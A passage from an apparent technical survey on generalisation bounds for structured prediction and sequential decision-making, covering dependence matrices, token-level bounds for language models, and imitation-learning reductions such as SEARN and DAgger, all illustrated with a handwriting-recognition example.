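The 600 training words contain about 4,800 letters, but the sample size in the bounds so far is 600. The difference matters most when the outputs are few and long, like the three websites in Taskar and colleagues' hypertext experiment.

Counting each letter as an example tightens the bound if all the letters are independent. For one fixed predictor that reads letter by letter, the Hoeffding term at δ = 0.05 is 0.050 with 600 examples, one per word, and 0.018 with 4,800, one per letter. But if every word repeats one letter eight times, with the same image each time, the predictor gets all eight right or all eight wrong. The last seven letters then add no information, so the correct count is 600.

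Real words lie between these extremes. If every letter has the same chance of error and the errors on any two letters have correlation r, the average error over a word of l letters has the same variance as an average over l/(1 + (l − 1)r) independent letters. For l = 8, that is 8 letters at r = 0, 3.3 at r = 0.2 and 1 at r = 1. A generalisation bound can't use this formula directly, because r depends on the predictor and the bound has to hold for every predictor in the class. The bound needs limits on how strongly the letters depend on one another in the data and on how much one letter can affect the predictions for the others.

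### How much one letter reveals about the rest

London, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Collective Stability in Structured Prediction*, measured the dependence in the data with a matrix Γ that has one row and one column for each of the l parts. Its diagonal entries are 1. For i < j, Γ_ij is the most that the distribution of parts j to l can change when part i changes from one value to another and the parts before i stay fixed. The change is measured in total variation distance (the largest change in the probability of any event), and the maximum is over all values of parts 1 to i. The norm ‖Γ‖ is the largest row sum, so it is 1 if the parts are independent and l if they are identical.

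Now let f be any function of the l parts that changes by at most c/l when one part changes, such as the average loss over a word. An inequality of Kontorovich and Ramanan from 2008 gives

$$P\big(f(Z)-\mathbb{E}f(Z)\ge\varepsilon\big)\le\exp\left(-\frac{2l\varepsilon^2}{c^2\|\Gamma\|^2}\right).$$

With independent parts and c = 1, this inequality reduces to Hoeffding's inequality for l examples. With m independent words, ml replaces l. Counting each word as one example gives e^{−2mε²}, so the new inequality is better only if c‖Γ‖ is less than √l, which is 2.83 for eight letters. If a letter's influence halves with each position, ‖Γ‖ is 1.99 and the new inequality is a little better. If the influence falls by only 30% per position, ‖Γ‖ is 3.14 and counting each word as one example gives a better bound.

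Long outputs gain much more, provided ‖Γ‖ stays small as they grow. Conditions that keep it small are called mixing conditions, and London, Huang and Getoor (2016) proved that two of them suffice in *Stability and Generalization in Structured Prediction*. In a chain, if the influence at distance k is at most ε/k², then ‖Γ‖ is at most 1 + 1.645ε, whatever the length. In a graph where each part has at most Δ neighbours, the number of parts at distance k can grow like Δ^k, so the influence has to fall faster. If it is at most (Δ + ε)^{−k}, then ‖Γ‖ is at most 1 + Δ/ε.

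Handwriting probably fails these conditions. A part consists of a letter and its image, and Γ takes the worst case over all images. One distinctive t can identify the writer, which changes the likely shapes of all the later letters, however far along the word they are. The entries of Γ are then near 1 at every distance, and ‖Γ‖ is near 8.

Mustafa and colleagues study a related problem, in which whole examples depend on one another. They assume m independent documents, each with J sentences, where the dependence between sentences fades with distance. A standard argument for such data cuts each document into blocks of *a* sentences and keeps every other block, so that the gaps make the kept blocks nearly independent. In their bound, the complexity term shrinks like √(2*a*/(mJ)), as if there were mJ/(2*a*) examples. The block length must satisfy 2m(J/(2*a*) − 1)β(*a*) < δ, where β(*a*) measures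 the dependence that remains across a gap of *a* sentences.

With 100 documents of 1,000 sentences and β(a) = e^{−a}, blocks of 10 sentences are too short for δ = 0.05, but blocks of 20 work. The bound then has 2,500 examples, far more than the 100 documents and far fewer than the 100,000 sentences. In the full handwriting dataset, the 150 writers, with about 40 words each, play the role of documents. A writer's style persists from word to word, so the only safe block length is a = J/2, which gives 150 examples. The result counts sentences rather than the parts inside them because it does not address how a joint predictor ties together the parts of one output.

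### When one image changes the whole word

A chain model that labels each image n or u can have large weights that favour equal neighbours. If the evidence for the two letters is nearly balanced, a small change to one image can turn the prediction from "nnnnnnnn" into "uuuuuuuu". When the correct word is "nnnnnnnn", the Hamming loss jumps from 0 to 1, so c = l in the inequality above, and long words bring no benefit even if their letters are independent.

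London and colleagues (2013) therefore require collective stability, which means that changing one input changes the predictions by at most β, summed over all parts. They show by counterexample that picking the highest-scoring output can make β proportional to l, the worst possible growth. They instead predict probabilities for each part by maximising the score plus an entropy term that favours spread-out probabilities. The entropy makes the objective strongly curved, so its maximum moves only gradually when an input changes. If κ measures the curvature, β is at most a constant times 1/√κ. Their bound then shrinks like √(ln(ml)/(ml)), even for m = 1.

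However, the proof treats κ as a constant, and for entropy κ shrinks as the output gets longer. Suppose each of l letters has two equally likely readings, and all l probabilities shift by the same small amount t. The change in entropy grows like lt², but the definition of κ compares it with the square of the total shift, which grows like l²t². So κ is at most 1/l, and the limit on β grows like √l, which cancels the gain from longer outputs.

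In 2014 the same group combined collective stability with PAC-Bayes and relaxed the requirement that it hold uniformly, but still needed a strongly curved objective. London and colleagues dropped this in 2016 by looking at the loss instead of the predictions. With u(y') again the number of wrong letters in y', the ramp loss is

$$\frac1l\left(\max_{y'}\big[u(y')+h(x,y')\big]-\max_{y''}h(x,y'')\right).$$

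The ramp loss is never smaller than the Hamming loss and never larger than the max-margin Markov network penalty divided by l. It depends only on how high the maximum scores are, not on which words attain them. If one image changes, and images have norm at most 1, the score of each word moves by at most 2‖w‖, so neither maximum moves by more than that. Changing the true letter moves u by at most 1. The ramp loss therefore changes by at most (4‖w‖ + 1)/l. In the example with n and u, it is close to 1 whichever word scores highest, because it penalises near ties.

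This turns the PAC-Bayes theorem into a bound that counts letters. If changing one part changes the loss by at most β/l, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior Q,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}R(w)\le\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\hat R_S(w)+2\beta\|\Gamma\|\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2ml}}.$$

The theorem allows a small set of bad inputs on which the loss is unstable, but the bound then holds with lower probability. The paper also removes the randomness from the predictor by using a very narrow posterior around the trained weights. This works because a slight change in the weights hardly changes the ramp loss.

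### Why the weights must be shared

The bound falls as 1/√(ml) only if KL, ‖Γ‖ and β all stay small as the outputs grow. To keep KL small, London and colleagues stress that the parts must share weights. If the model uses the same weights for every letter, each t in the data is a small training example for those weights. With separate weights for each position, the handwriting chain would have 31,356 weights instead of 4,004, and every extra letter would add another 4,004 (3,328 for its image and 676 for its link to the previous letter). Each word would then give each set of weights only one example. In their derandomised bounds the KL term is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so it would grow as fast as l, and the rate would fall back to 1/√m.

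Models with many links per part can lose the advantage too. If the pair factors depend on the inputs and a part can have up to √l neighbours, β grows like √l and the rate is again 1/√m. This is a concern for websites, where one home page may link to most of the other pages.

For the chain, with weights and images of length at most 1 and pair weights that ignore the pixels, the results of the 2016 paper give a complexity term of

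$$10\,\|\Gamma\|\sqrt{\frac{V\ln(2m|G|)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2ml}},$$

where V is the number of weights and |G| = 15 counts the letters and the links between them. With 600 words and independent letters it is about 20. It falls to 1 at about 410,000 words, or at a single chain of about 3.3 million independent letters. So the theorem does show that one example can be enough, but the example has to be enormous.

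That guarantee also concerns new draws of the whole structure from the same distribution. The analysis assumes that every example has the same graph, so it covers eight-letter words or websites of one fixed shape. A model trained on one department's website therefore has a guarantee only for department websites with the same graph and drawn from the same distribution, and one website is little evidence of how much departments vary. The guarantee also depends on ‖Γ‖, which the data distribution determines and the learner usually doesn't know. London and colleagues leave estimating it from data to future research.

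### Milder measures of dependence

Conditions on Γ are hard to meet partly because Γ takes a worst case over every value of every part. *Localized Structured Prediction* (Ciliberto, Bach and Rudi, 2018) instead uses average correlations, which can be measured. It makes two assumptions.

- Between-locality: each output part depends only on the matching input part, and the relation is the same at every position.
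- Within-locality: the similarity between two parts of one input, minus the similarity expected between parts of unrelated inputs, is at most r²e^{−γd}. Here d is the distance between the parts, r² is the greatest possible similarity, and γ sets how fast the excess fades.

Parts may overlap, so in handwriting recognition a part could be a window of three letters. Single letters would satisfy between-locality only if spelling added no information about a letter beyond what its image provides, and then there would be no reason to use a chain model.

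Their method breaks the training examples into parts and draws a random sample of them. For a new input it finds training parts that look similar, using kernel ridge regression to weigh the similarities, and then picks the output whose parts have the lowest weighted loss against the labels of those training parts. For sequences of l parts, the expected loss of the resulting predictor exceeds that of the best possible predictor by at most a constant times

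$$\left(\frac{s}{ml}\right)^{1/4},\qquad s=\frac{r^2}{l}\sum_{p,q=1}^{l}e^{-\gamma|p-q|}.$$

If all the parts are copies, γ = 0 and s = r²l, so l cancels and the rate is m^{−1/4}. If the parts are nearly uncorrelated, s is about r² and the rate is (ml)^{−1/4}. If the correlation between letters halves with each position of distance, s is 2.5r² for an eight-letter word, so 600 such words count as about 1,900 uncorrelated letters.

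The power of 1/4 makes the benefit modest, since going from 600 examples to 4,800 shrinks m^{−1/4} only from 0.20 to 0.12. The rate is slow because the proof bounds the excess loss by the distance between an estimated regression function and the true one, and the square of that distance shrinks like 1/√(ml). This rate isn't directly comparable with the 1/√(ml) of London and colleagues, which bounds the gap between training and expected loss. That gap can be small even for a bad predictor. Ciliberto and colleagues bound how much worse the predictor is than the best possible one, assuming that the kernel can represent the true relation.

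There is good evidence for within-locality in images. In 100 photographs from ImageNet, the excess similarity between patches fell extremely fast with distance, and fingerprint images showed the same pattern. Ciliberto and colleagues then trained on 50 fingerprint images to predict ridge direction at every pixel, and tested on 30. Over ten random splits, the methods that learned from patches consistently beat their whole-image counterparts. A patch method trained with squared error generally did worse than one that used the task's own loss for angles.

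A simulation with 100 training examples controlled the correlation between parts directly. With many weakly correlated parts, pooling them into one regression beat both a single regression on whole inputs and a separate regression for each part. As the theorem predicts, this advantage shrank as the parts became copies of each other. The data satisfied between-locality by construction, so the simulation checks the theory but gives little evidence of how often real problems fit it.

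### Dependence as a recipe for generating data

Boll and Schnörr keep joint prediction but replace total variation with a measure of how far parts of the output move. They model the data as noise with independent coordinates passed through a map T. The map is triangular, meaning that the first part of the output depends only on the first noise value, the second part on the first two, and so on. Each part also increases with its own noise value. Such a map, called a Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement, makes it easy to ask how far part j would move on average if part i changed and the noise for all later parts stayed the same. L_ij bounds that average movement relative to the change in part i.

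The matrix D, which plays the role of Γ, has 1 on the diagonal, the limits L_ij above it and 0 below. Boll and Schnörr call the scaled version a Wasserstein dependency matrix. Using Wasserstein distance instead of total variation could matter for handwriting. If a slightly more slanted t comes with slightly more slanted later letters, total variation may be close to 1 because the exact images differ, but L_ij can be moderate because they differ only slightly.

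Their bound holds for all posteriors Q with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}R(w)\le\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\hat R_S(w)+\frac{2\|\rho\|}{l}\,\|Ds\|\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}+\xi.$$

Here ‖ρ‖ is the greatest distance between two values of a part, ξ bounds the probability of a set of bad inputs that the analysis excludes, and s_i is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in part i. The paper defines s_i on the average loss over the parts, but the bound then divides by l twice. For independent letters read one at a time, it would shrink faster than an average of ml independent numbers can converge to its mean. The formula makes sense if s_i refers to the total loss. Then s_i = 1 in the case of independent letters, ‖Ds‖ = √l, and the rate is 1/√(ml). If all the parts depend strongly on one another, ‖Ds‖ grows like l and the rate depends only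 on m.

Assuming that T exists is a weak requirement, since every distribution without atoms (single values with positive probability) has such a map. Letter labels and black-or-white pixels are atoms, though, so that result does not cover the handwriting data. Boll and Schnörr's own example predicts a continuous quantity, the signed distance of each pixel from a boundary. The stronger assumption is that the L_ij are small, and verifying it requires knowing T. T could be learned from data, but Boll and Schnörr say it is an open question how closely a learned map matches the true distribution.

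The paper does offer a partial test. One chooses values for L_ij, counts an input as bad if it violates them, and estimates the share of bad inputs from n examples. The test adds √(ln(2/ε)/2n) to this estimate, where ε is the allowed chance of error. With n = 600 words and ε = 0.05, the added term is 0.055. Longer words don't reduce it, so the test can't support a guarantee from one example. Testing a single input also requires a reliable bound on an average over all the noise. The paper gives no method for computing this bound and reports no results on real data.

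The 2016 bound of London and colleagues holds for any distribution. It uses Markov random fields, which are graph-based models, only to show when ‖Γ‖ is small. Boll and Schnörr overstate the contrast with their own approach when they say that London and colleagues assume the data follow such a model. Neither group has computed its dependence matrix for a real dataset.

### Counting the tokens of a language model

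Researchers have computed numerical bounds for language models without using the dependence matrix. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) counted whole documents as independent examples. There are far fewer documents than tokens, so the bounds were non-vacuous only for heavily compressed versions of GPT-2 that generated ungrammatical text.

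Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens. Their proof looks at the model's loss on each token minus its expected loss given the preceding text. These differences depend on one another, but each has mean zero once the earlier text is fixed, so they form what probabilists call a martingale difference sequence. Azuma's inequality limits their sum much as Hoeffding's does for independent numbers, with no mixing condition. For N tokens, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in a countable class satisfies

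$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2p_h(X_i|x_{<i})\,\big|\,x_{<i}\big]\le-\frac1N\log_2p_h(x_{\le N})+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2N}}.$$

This is the finite-class bound with ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln M. If a model compresses to C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69C. Δ is the range of the loss, and mixing a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions keeps it finite.

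The largest model covered was LLaMA2-70B, with 70 billion weights stored at 2 to 4 bits each, on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per weight, the square root is 0.20. If the mixture contains 10% uniform guessing over LLaMA2's 32,000 tokens, Δ is about 18 bits and the added term is about 3.6 bits per token. Uniform guessing has a loss of 15 bits per token, so a meaningful bound is possible. If documents of, say, 1,000 tokens were counted as the examples instead, the added term would be 32 times as large and the bound would be vacuous.

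The bound is convenient because its left-hand side is the expected loss when the contexts stay exactly as they were in training and only the next token is drawn afresh. For a handwriting reader, this would be like keeping the first seven letters of each training word and redrawing the eighth. The bound therefore doesn't cover new contexts. It also doesn't cover the errors that can build up when a model continues its own output, because it measures prediction on real text.

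Lotfi and colleagues argue that the quantity is still informative because many contexts allow many different next tokens, so a model that had only memorised the training text would do badly on redrawn tokens. They also estimated the quantity for GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, using LLaMA2-7B to redraw the tokens. It had a 97.9% correlation with average accuracy on other tasks and a 99.1% correlation with perplexity. The comparison covers only a few model sizes, and larger models do better on almost everything, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they appear.

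The complexity term in the 2024 bounds also tends not to shrink as models grow. If every weight takes a fixed number of bits, the code grows in proportion to the model. Developers usually increase the training data in step with the model, so the ratio of code to data, on which the complexity term depends, stays about the same. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) avoid using a fixed number of bits per weight by describing how to train the model instead of listing its weights.

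1. A student model generates many candidate batches of training text from a random seed that the sender and receiver share.
2. A stronger teacher model, typically one that trains on real data, picks a batch in such a way that the chosen text follows the teacher's own distribution.
3. The code records only the index of the chosen batch. This takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, which is almost nothing where the two models agree.
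4. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats. The receiver can rebuild the student from the indices without ever seeing the teacher.

For models trained with the usual balance of size and data, the code is about 1 bit per weight. In a bound like that of Lotfi and colleagues, going from 4 bits to 1 would halve the complexity term. Qiu and colleagues report the best bounds so far for language models with billions of weights, better than those from 4-bit storage even when the latter are computed as if rounding the weights did no harm. Their bounds also tighten as models grow, because the code grows more slowly than the training data. At equal loss, larger models had shorter codes despite having more weights.

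The bound depends only on the length of the code, which takes about 2.3 times the arithmetic of ordinary training to compute. Writing the code out can be prohibitively slow, since a standard method draws about 2^KL candidates per step. The bound applies to the student, not the teacher, though the student's loss closely tracks the teacher's.

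## What is guaranteed when the output is built one decision at a time?

A language model chooses each token based on the tokens before it, and a handwriting recogniser can work the same way. It picks the first letter from the images, then uses the images and that letter to pick the second, and so on. Each choice is an ordinary 26-way classification, so an eight-letter word takes eight classifications instead of a search through 26^8 candidates.

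Researchers call the rule that makes these choices a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Its input is the images and the prefix, meaning the letters chosen so far. A policy that uses only the current image and the previous letter has 26 × (128 + 26) = 4,004 weights, exactly as many as the chain. It could also use the whole prefix without making prediction much slower, whereas Viterbi slows down exponentially as factors cover more letters. However, the policy cannot revise earlier choices, so a wrong letter stays in the word and every later choice depends on a prefix that contains it.

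Most of the older theory here consists of reductions, theorems that turn a guarantee about classification into one about whole outputs. They are attractive because 26-way classification already has good bounds.

### How mistakes compound

The simplest way to train a policy is to cut each training word into eight examples. Each example pairs the images and the correct prefix with the correct next letter, so 600 words give 4,800 examples. Let ε be the average chance, over the l positions, that the policy picks a wrong letter after a correct prefix. On a new word, however, the prefix consists of the policy's own predictions, which may be wrong.

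1. Let ε_t be the error rate at position t after a correct prefix. The chance that the first mistake happens at position t is at most ε_t.
2. After that mistake the prefix is of a kind that never occurred in training, so ε puts no limit on later errors. In the worst case every remaining letter is wrong, which makes at most l wrong letters in all.
3. The expected number of wrong letters is therefore at most l(ε_1 + … + ε_l) = l²ε.

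*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved a quadratic bound of this form. Imitation learning trains a program to copy an expert's actions, such as a driver's steering. In handwriting recognition, the correct transcription takes the place of the expert's actions.

The quadratic growth can really happen. Suppose the correct word is a string of n's, and the reader copies the previous letter but slips with probability ε, writing u for n or n for u. After one slip it goes on writing u until a second slip puts it right. Its expected number of wrong letters is

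$$\frac{l}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{l+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12,$$

which is the formula in a lower bound that Matti Kääriäinen gave in 2006. For small ε it is about l²ε/2.

| Letters | Error rate after correct prefixes | Wrong letters if mistakes did not spread (lε) | Wrong letters for the copying reader | Bound (l²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 476 | 10,000 |
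| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 47 | 100 |

The effect is modest for eight letters, but for a thousand, an error rate of one in ten thousand still makes about 5% of the output wrong, and at 1% the bound is vacuous. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, approximate Kääriäinen's formula by l/2 whenever ε is small or l is large. This approximation is accurate only when lε is large. At 1% and eight letters, it gives 4 wrong letters instead of 0.34.

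### SEARN

Daumé and colleagues' algorithm, SEARN, trains the classifier on the kind of prefix it will receive at prediction time. It starts with a policy that uses the correct answers and gradually replaces it with a learned one.

1. The initial policy sees the correct word, which is available during training. At each position it picks the letter that leads to the lowest final loss. For Hamming loss this is simply the correct letter.
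2. The current policy reads every training word. At each position, SEARN tries all 26 letters, lets the current policy finish the word after each one, and records the loss. A letter's cost is its loss minus that of the best letter. With 600 words, this gives 4,800 examples, each with 26 costs.
3. An ordinary learning algorithm trains a new classifier to pick letters with a low cost.
4. SEARN mixes the new classifier into the policy. At every decision, the mixture uses the new classifier with probability β and the old policy otherwise.
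5. SEARN repeats steps 2 to 4 until the mixture hardly ever uses the initial policy. It then drops the initial policy, which would need the correct word.

Step 2 needs only the loss of complete words, so SEARN works with edit distance or any other loss.

Write π for the initial policy and c_max for the expected loss of the worst possible output. Let ℓ_avg be the expected cost of each round's new classifier on that round's examples, averaged over the rounds. Theorem 2 of the paper is that with β = 1/l³ and 2l³ ln l rounds, the final policy satisfies

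$$R(h_{\text{last}})\le R(\pi)+2\,l\,\ell_{\text{avg}}\ln l+\frac{(1+\ln l)\,c_{\max}}{l}.$$

The proof bounds how much the loss can rise in each round. The new classifier makes exactly one of the l decisions with probability at most lβ, and the loss then rises on average by its cost ℓ. It makes two or more decisions with probability at most l²β²/2, and the loss is then at most c_max. So one round adds at most lβℓ + ½l²β²c_max. Over C/β rounds, these bounds add up to Clℓ_avg + ½Cl²βc_max. Dropping the initial policy adds at most le^{−C}c_max, because the mixture would still have used that policy somewhere in the word with probability at most le^{−C}. Setting C = 2 ln l and β = 1/l³ gives the theorem.

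For eight letters the theorem requires 2,129 rounds, and its last term is 0.38 for Hamming loss even if every classifier is perfect. For a thousand letters the last term falls to 0.008, but the number of rounds rises to 14 billion. Miao and Rao criticised SEARN for both the many rounds and the loose bound. Daumé and colleagues call the settings pessimistic, because the proof assumes that each new classifier always disagrees with the old policy. In practice they choose β on held-out data.

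The theorem replaces l² with l ln l, but ℓ_avg can also grow with l. The cost inside ℓ_avg is the cost of a mistake when the current policy finishes the word. For a policy like the copying reader, one wrong letter can spoil all the rest, so ℓ_avg can be about l times the error rate, which makes the bound quadratic again. SEARN's guarantee is therefore good only if the learned policy recovers from its own mistakes.

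Daumé and colleagues tested SEARN on the handwriting data, training it on about 600 or about 6,000 words. The table gives the percentage of letters read correctly.

| Classifier | Separate letters, 600 words | SEARN, 600 words | Separate letters, 6,000 words | SEARN, 6,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 65.6 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 76.9 |
| Logistic regression | 68.7 | 73.8 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Linear support vector machine | 75.8 | 82.1 | 82.4 | 90.6 |
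| Quadratic support vector machine | 82.6 | 87.6 | 82.5 | 90.9 |

SEARN roughly matched max-margin Markov networks, which scored 81.0 with linear features and 87.0 with quadratic ones when trained on 600 words. SEARN kept the ten best partial words at each step instead of one, so it was less greedy than a strictly letter-by-letter method. Training the linear support vector machine on ten times as much data improved its score about as much as using SEARN did.

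### DAgger

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a simpler algorithm for training on realistic prefixes.

1. Train a policy on correct prefixes.
2. Let it read training words. Record every prefix it produces, together with the correct next letter.
3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, train a new policy on the whole collection, and return to step 2.
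4. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best on held-out data.

If the policy starts "standing" with "sl", the collection gains an example with the prefix "sl" and the right answer "a". Later policies learn from it to read an "a" after a wrong "l". DAgger doesn't try all 26 letters, so a round takes much less computation than in SEARN.

Suppose a policy has error rate ε on the prefixes it produces itself, and that one wrong letter raises the total cost by at most u if the expert chooses every later letter. Consider hybrids that use the policy for the first t letters and the expert for the rest. Moving from t − 1 to t changes one decision, on a prefix the policy produced, and raises the cost by at most u if the policy disagrees with the expert there. Over all l moves, the extra cost is at most ulε. If the cost is the number of wrong letters, u is 1, since the expert reads the remaining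 letters correctly whatever came before. At worst u is l, and the bound is l²ε again.

To find a policy with a low error rate on its own prefixes, Ross and colleagues treat the rounds as an online learning problem, in which a learner commits to a policy before seeing the data used to score it. With a no-regret method, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. In round i the scoring data are the prefixes that policy i produced, so the average loss of the policies on their own prefixes is at most ε_N + γ_N, where ε_N is the loss of the best single policy on the prefixes from all N rounds and γ_N is the average regret, which shrinks towards zero. At least one policy must do as well as the average, so its loss is also within this bound.

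Write J for the expected total cost over the l steps and π* for the expert. For a strongly convex, bounded surrogate loss that is never below the error rate, and with unlimited data in each round, Theorem 3.2 states that about ul rounds, up to logarithms, produce a policy with

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,l\,\varepsilon_N+O(1).$$

With only a constant number of words per round, the same form of guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ after order u²l² ln(1/δ) rounds, with the training loss in place of ε_N. For a per-letter loss between 0 and 1, Azuma's inequality adds a term of √(2 ln(1/δ)/(nN)), where n is the number of words per round. At δ = 0.05, reducing this term to 1/l takes about 380 words in total when words have eight letters and 6 million when they have a thousand. Each round needs new words, because a policy's loss would be misleadingly low on words used to train it.

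DAgger needs far fewer rounds than SEARN's theorem requires, but it needs a no-regret learner, typically with a convex loss, whereas SEARN accepts any classifier. The term ε_N can also be large, because it includes prefixes from the poor early policies and there may be no single policy that does well on all the prefixes.

The experiments suggest that how much errors compound depends on how much of the input the policy controls. In a racing game, a policy trained on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the human rarely got into trouble and so never demonstrated how to get out of it. A policy trained with DAgger stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. The effect was much smaller in handwriting recognition. A linear support vector machine got 82% of letters right when it classified each one separately, 83.6% when it also saw the previous letter and trained on correct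 prefixes, and 85.5% with DAgger. Ross and colleagues point out that only a small part of the input, the previous letter, comes from the policy.

### When the expert is poor

SEARN and DAgger guarantee results close to those of a reference policy, which is an initial policy or expert. This guarantee is weak if the reference policy is bad, for example an old set of rules for laying out a web page, where nobody knows the ideal layout. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) addressed this with LOLS, which uses the learned policy to reach each position and tries every action there. It then finishes the output using the reference policy with probability β and the learned policy otherwise.

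Let G_t be the expected loss that the learned policy π̄ could save by changing only its decision at step t, and let δ_N measure the average excess cost of the classifiers. Then

$$\beta\big[R(\bar\pi)-R(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+(1-\beta)\sum_{t=1}^{l}G_t\le l\,\delta_N.$$

If δ_N is small, the learned policy either roughly matches the reference and has little to gain from changing any single decision, or clearly beats the reference. Chang and colleagues also proved that if training uses the reference policy to reach each position, the classifiers can have vanishing regret on their training examples while the learned policy stays worse than the reference by a constant amount.

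Reaching a policy that no single change can improve may take on the order of 2^l updates, although the construction that shows this does not apply to Hamming loss. In a parsing experiment with a reference that chose arbitrary legal moves, LOLS attached 89.4% of words to the right parent and SEARN 63.4%. With an optimal reference, LOLS reached 90.5%. In part-of-speech tagging, where the reference was optimal, LOLS's mixture reached 94.1% accuracy, compared with 95.6% from finishing every output with the reference.

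### What a reduction leaves open

SEARN's theorem bounds the loss on words by ℓ_avg, the classifiers' expected cost on new examples. The theorem does not involve the sample size m, so ℓ_avg must still be bounded from a finite sample. *Unsupervised Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009) restates the theorem with the condition that the generated classification problems must be easy.

For a policy trained on correct prefixes, a standard bound for 26 classes supplies the missing step, and ln 26 is only 3.3. With 600 words and two values per weight, the finite-class bound adds 1.52 to the average error per letter, as it did for the chain. The reduction then multiplies the share of wrong letters by up to l, which raises the 1.52 to about 12. With DAgger and u = 1, the multiplier is 1, so the result is as loose as the chain's.

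Iterative methods have a further difficulty because, from the second round on, the examples are not independent of the policy used to create them, which was learned from the same training words. Using fresh words in each round would solve this, but 600 words are too few for SEARN's 2,129 rounds. One could instead bound the error for all policies and all prefixes at once, but the bound would have a larger complexity term.

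### Does length have to cost anything?

The l²ε bound treats ε as the only thing the data reveal. They reveal more. Take a class of M deterministic readers, one of which reads every word correctly, and suppose that training picks a reader that makes no mistake on m training words. A reader that misreads a fraction p of all words survives this test with probability at most e^{−pm}. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every survivor misreads at most

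$$\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{m}$$

of new words. No l appears, although the bound is on exact-match loss.

The argument still holds when the reader is trained on correct prefixes. Its first mistake in a word always follows a correct prefix, so a reader using its own predictions misreads a word exactly when it would make at least one mistake given correct prefixes. The older analysis used the data to bound only the average error per letter, then multiplied that bound by the word length l to bound the rate of misread words.

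In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) extended this idea to policies that give probabilities. Behaviour cloning is training on the expert's own states, here the correct prefixes. They minimise the log loss, which is the sum over all letters of the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the correct letter. Because a word's probability is the product of its letters' probabilities, this is maximum likelihood for whole words. If the class of M policies contains the expert, standard results bound the squared Hellinger distance between the learned and true distributions over words by 2 ln(M/δ)/m. This squared distance is the sum over all words of the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities, and lies between 0 and 2.

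If the expert is deterministic and the total loss lies between 0 and B, the learned policy's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at most

$$\frac{8B\ln(2M/\delta)}{m}.$$

For Hamming or exact-match loss, B is 1, so the bound does not depend on the length. For the number of wrong letters, B is the length l, so the bound is linear in l, whereas the earlier bound was quadratic.

The result depends on sharing weights across positions, as did the bounds that count letters. With a separate policy for each position, ln M grows in proportion to l, and the bound on the number of wrong letters becomes quadratic in l. An interactive method like DAgger can do better in that case, but generally not when weights are shared. Foster and colleagues prove that for every m and l there is a problem with two possible policies on which every algorithm, interactive or not, has an expected excess total cost of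 at least a constant times l/m.

An expert who acts at random is harder to learn from, for example one who reads a smudged letter as an n half the time and a u the other half. The leading term of the bound is then of order B√(ln(M/δ)/m) in the worst case, so keeping the total loss within a constant takes about l² training words. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this in general. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to a fixed range, the gap to the expert did not grow with the length of the task. The results for text generation were similar but less clear.

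For the handwriting policy with 4,004 two-valued weights, the simple elimination bound is 4.6 at 600 words and falls to 0.1 at about 27,800 words. The finite-class bound takes 139,000 words to reach 0.1, and it limits only the generalisation gap, not the loss itself. But the elimination bound assumes that some policy in the class makes no errors, and the best system in the SEARN experiments still got 9% of letters wrong.

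### Learning a next-token rule

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, ask the same question for infinite classes. They study a fixed rule that maps a string to its next token. Applying the rule l times to an input produces a chain of tokens, and the last token is the answer. They assume that some rule in the class is exactly right, and compare training on the whole chain with training on the answer alone. The table shows how the number of examples needed grows when each token can take two values, omitting factors that depend on the target error and δ.

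| Measure of the class of rules | Whole chain visible | Only the answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules, M | ln M | ln M |
| VC dimension, D | D ln l | D l |
| Littlestone dimension, D_L | D_L ln l | D_L ln l |

The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best online learner. It is at least as large as the VC dimension and can be infinite when the VC dimension is finite.

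When the chains are visible, whether a rule reproduces m chains of length l depends only on its outputs on the ml prefixes in the data. The proof therefore counts the different patterns of outputs that the class can produce on these prefixes. A class of VC dimension D can produce at most about (eml/D)^D patterns, and the logarithm of that number grows with l like D ln l. When only the answer is visible, the prefixes depend on the unknown rule. One input could lead to nearly 2^l of them, and the logarithm then grows like Dl.

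This linear growth is unavoidable. For every D and l, Joshi and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension D for which fewer than Dl/2 examples leave an error of at least 1/4 with probability at least 0.8. Using a different rule at each step also forces linear growth, even when the chains are visible. For larger alphabets, the Natarajan dimension replaces the VC dimension, with an extra factor of ln k.

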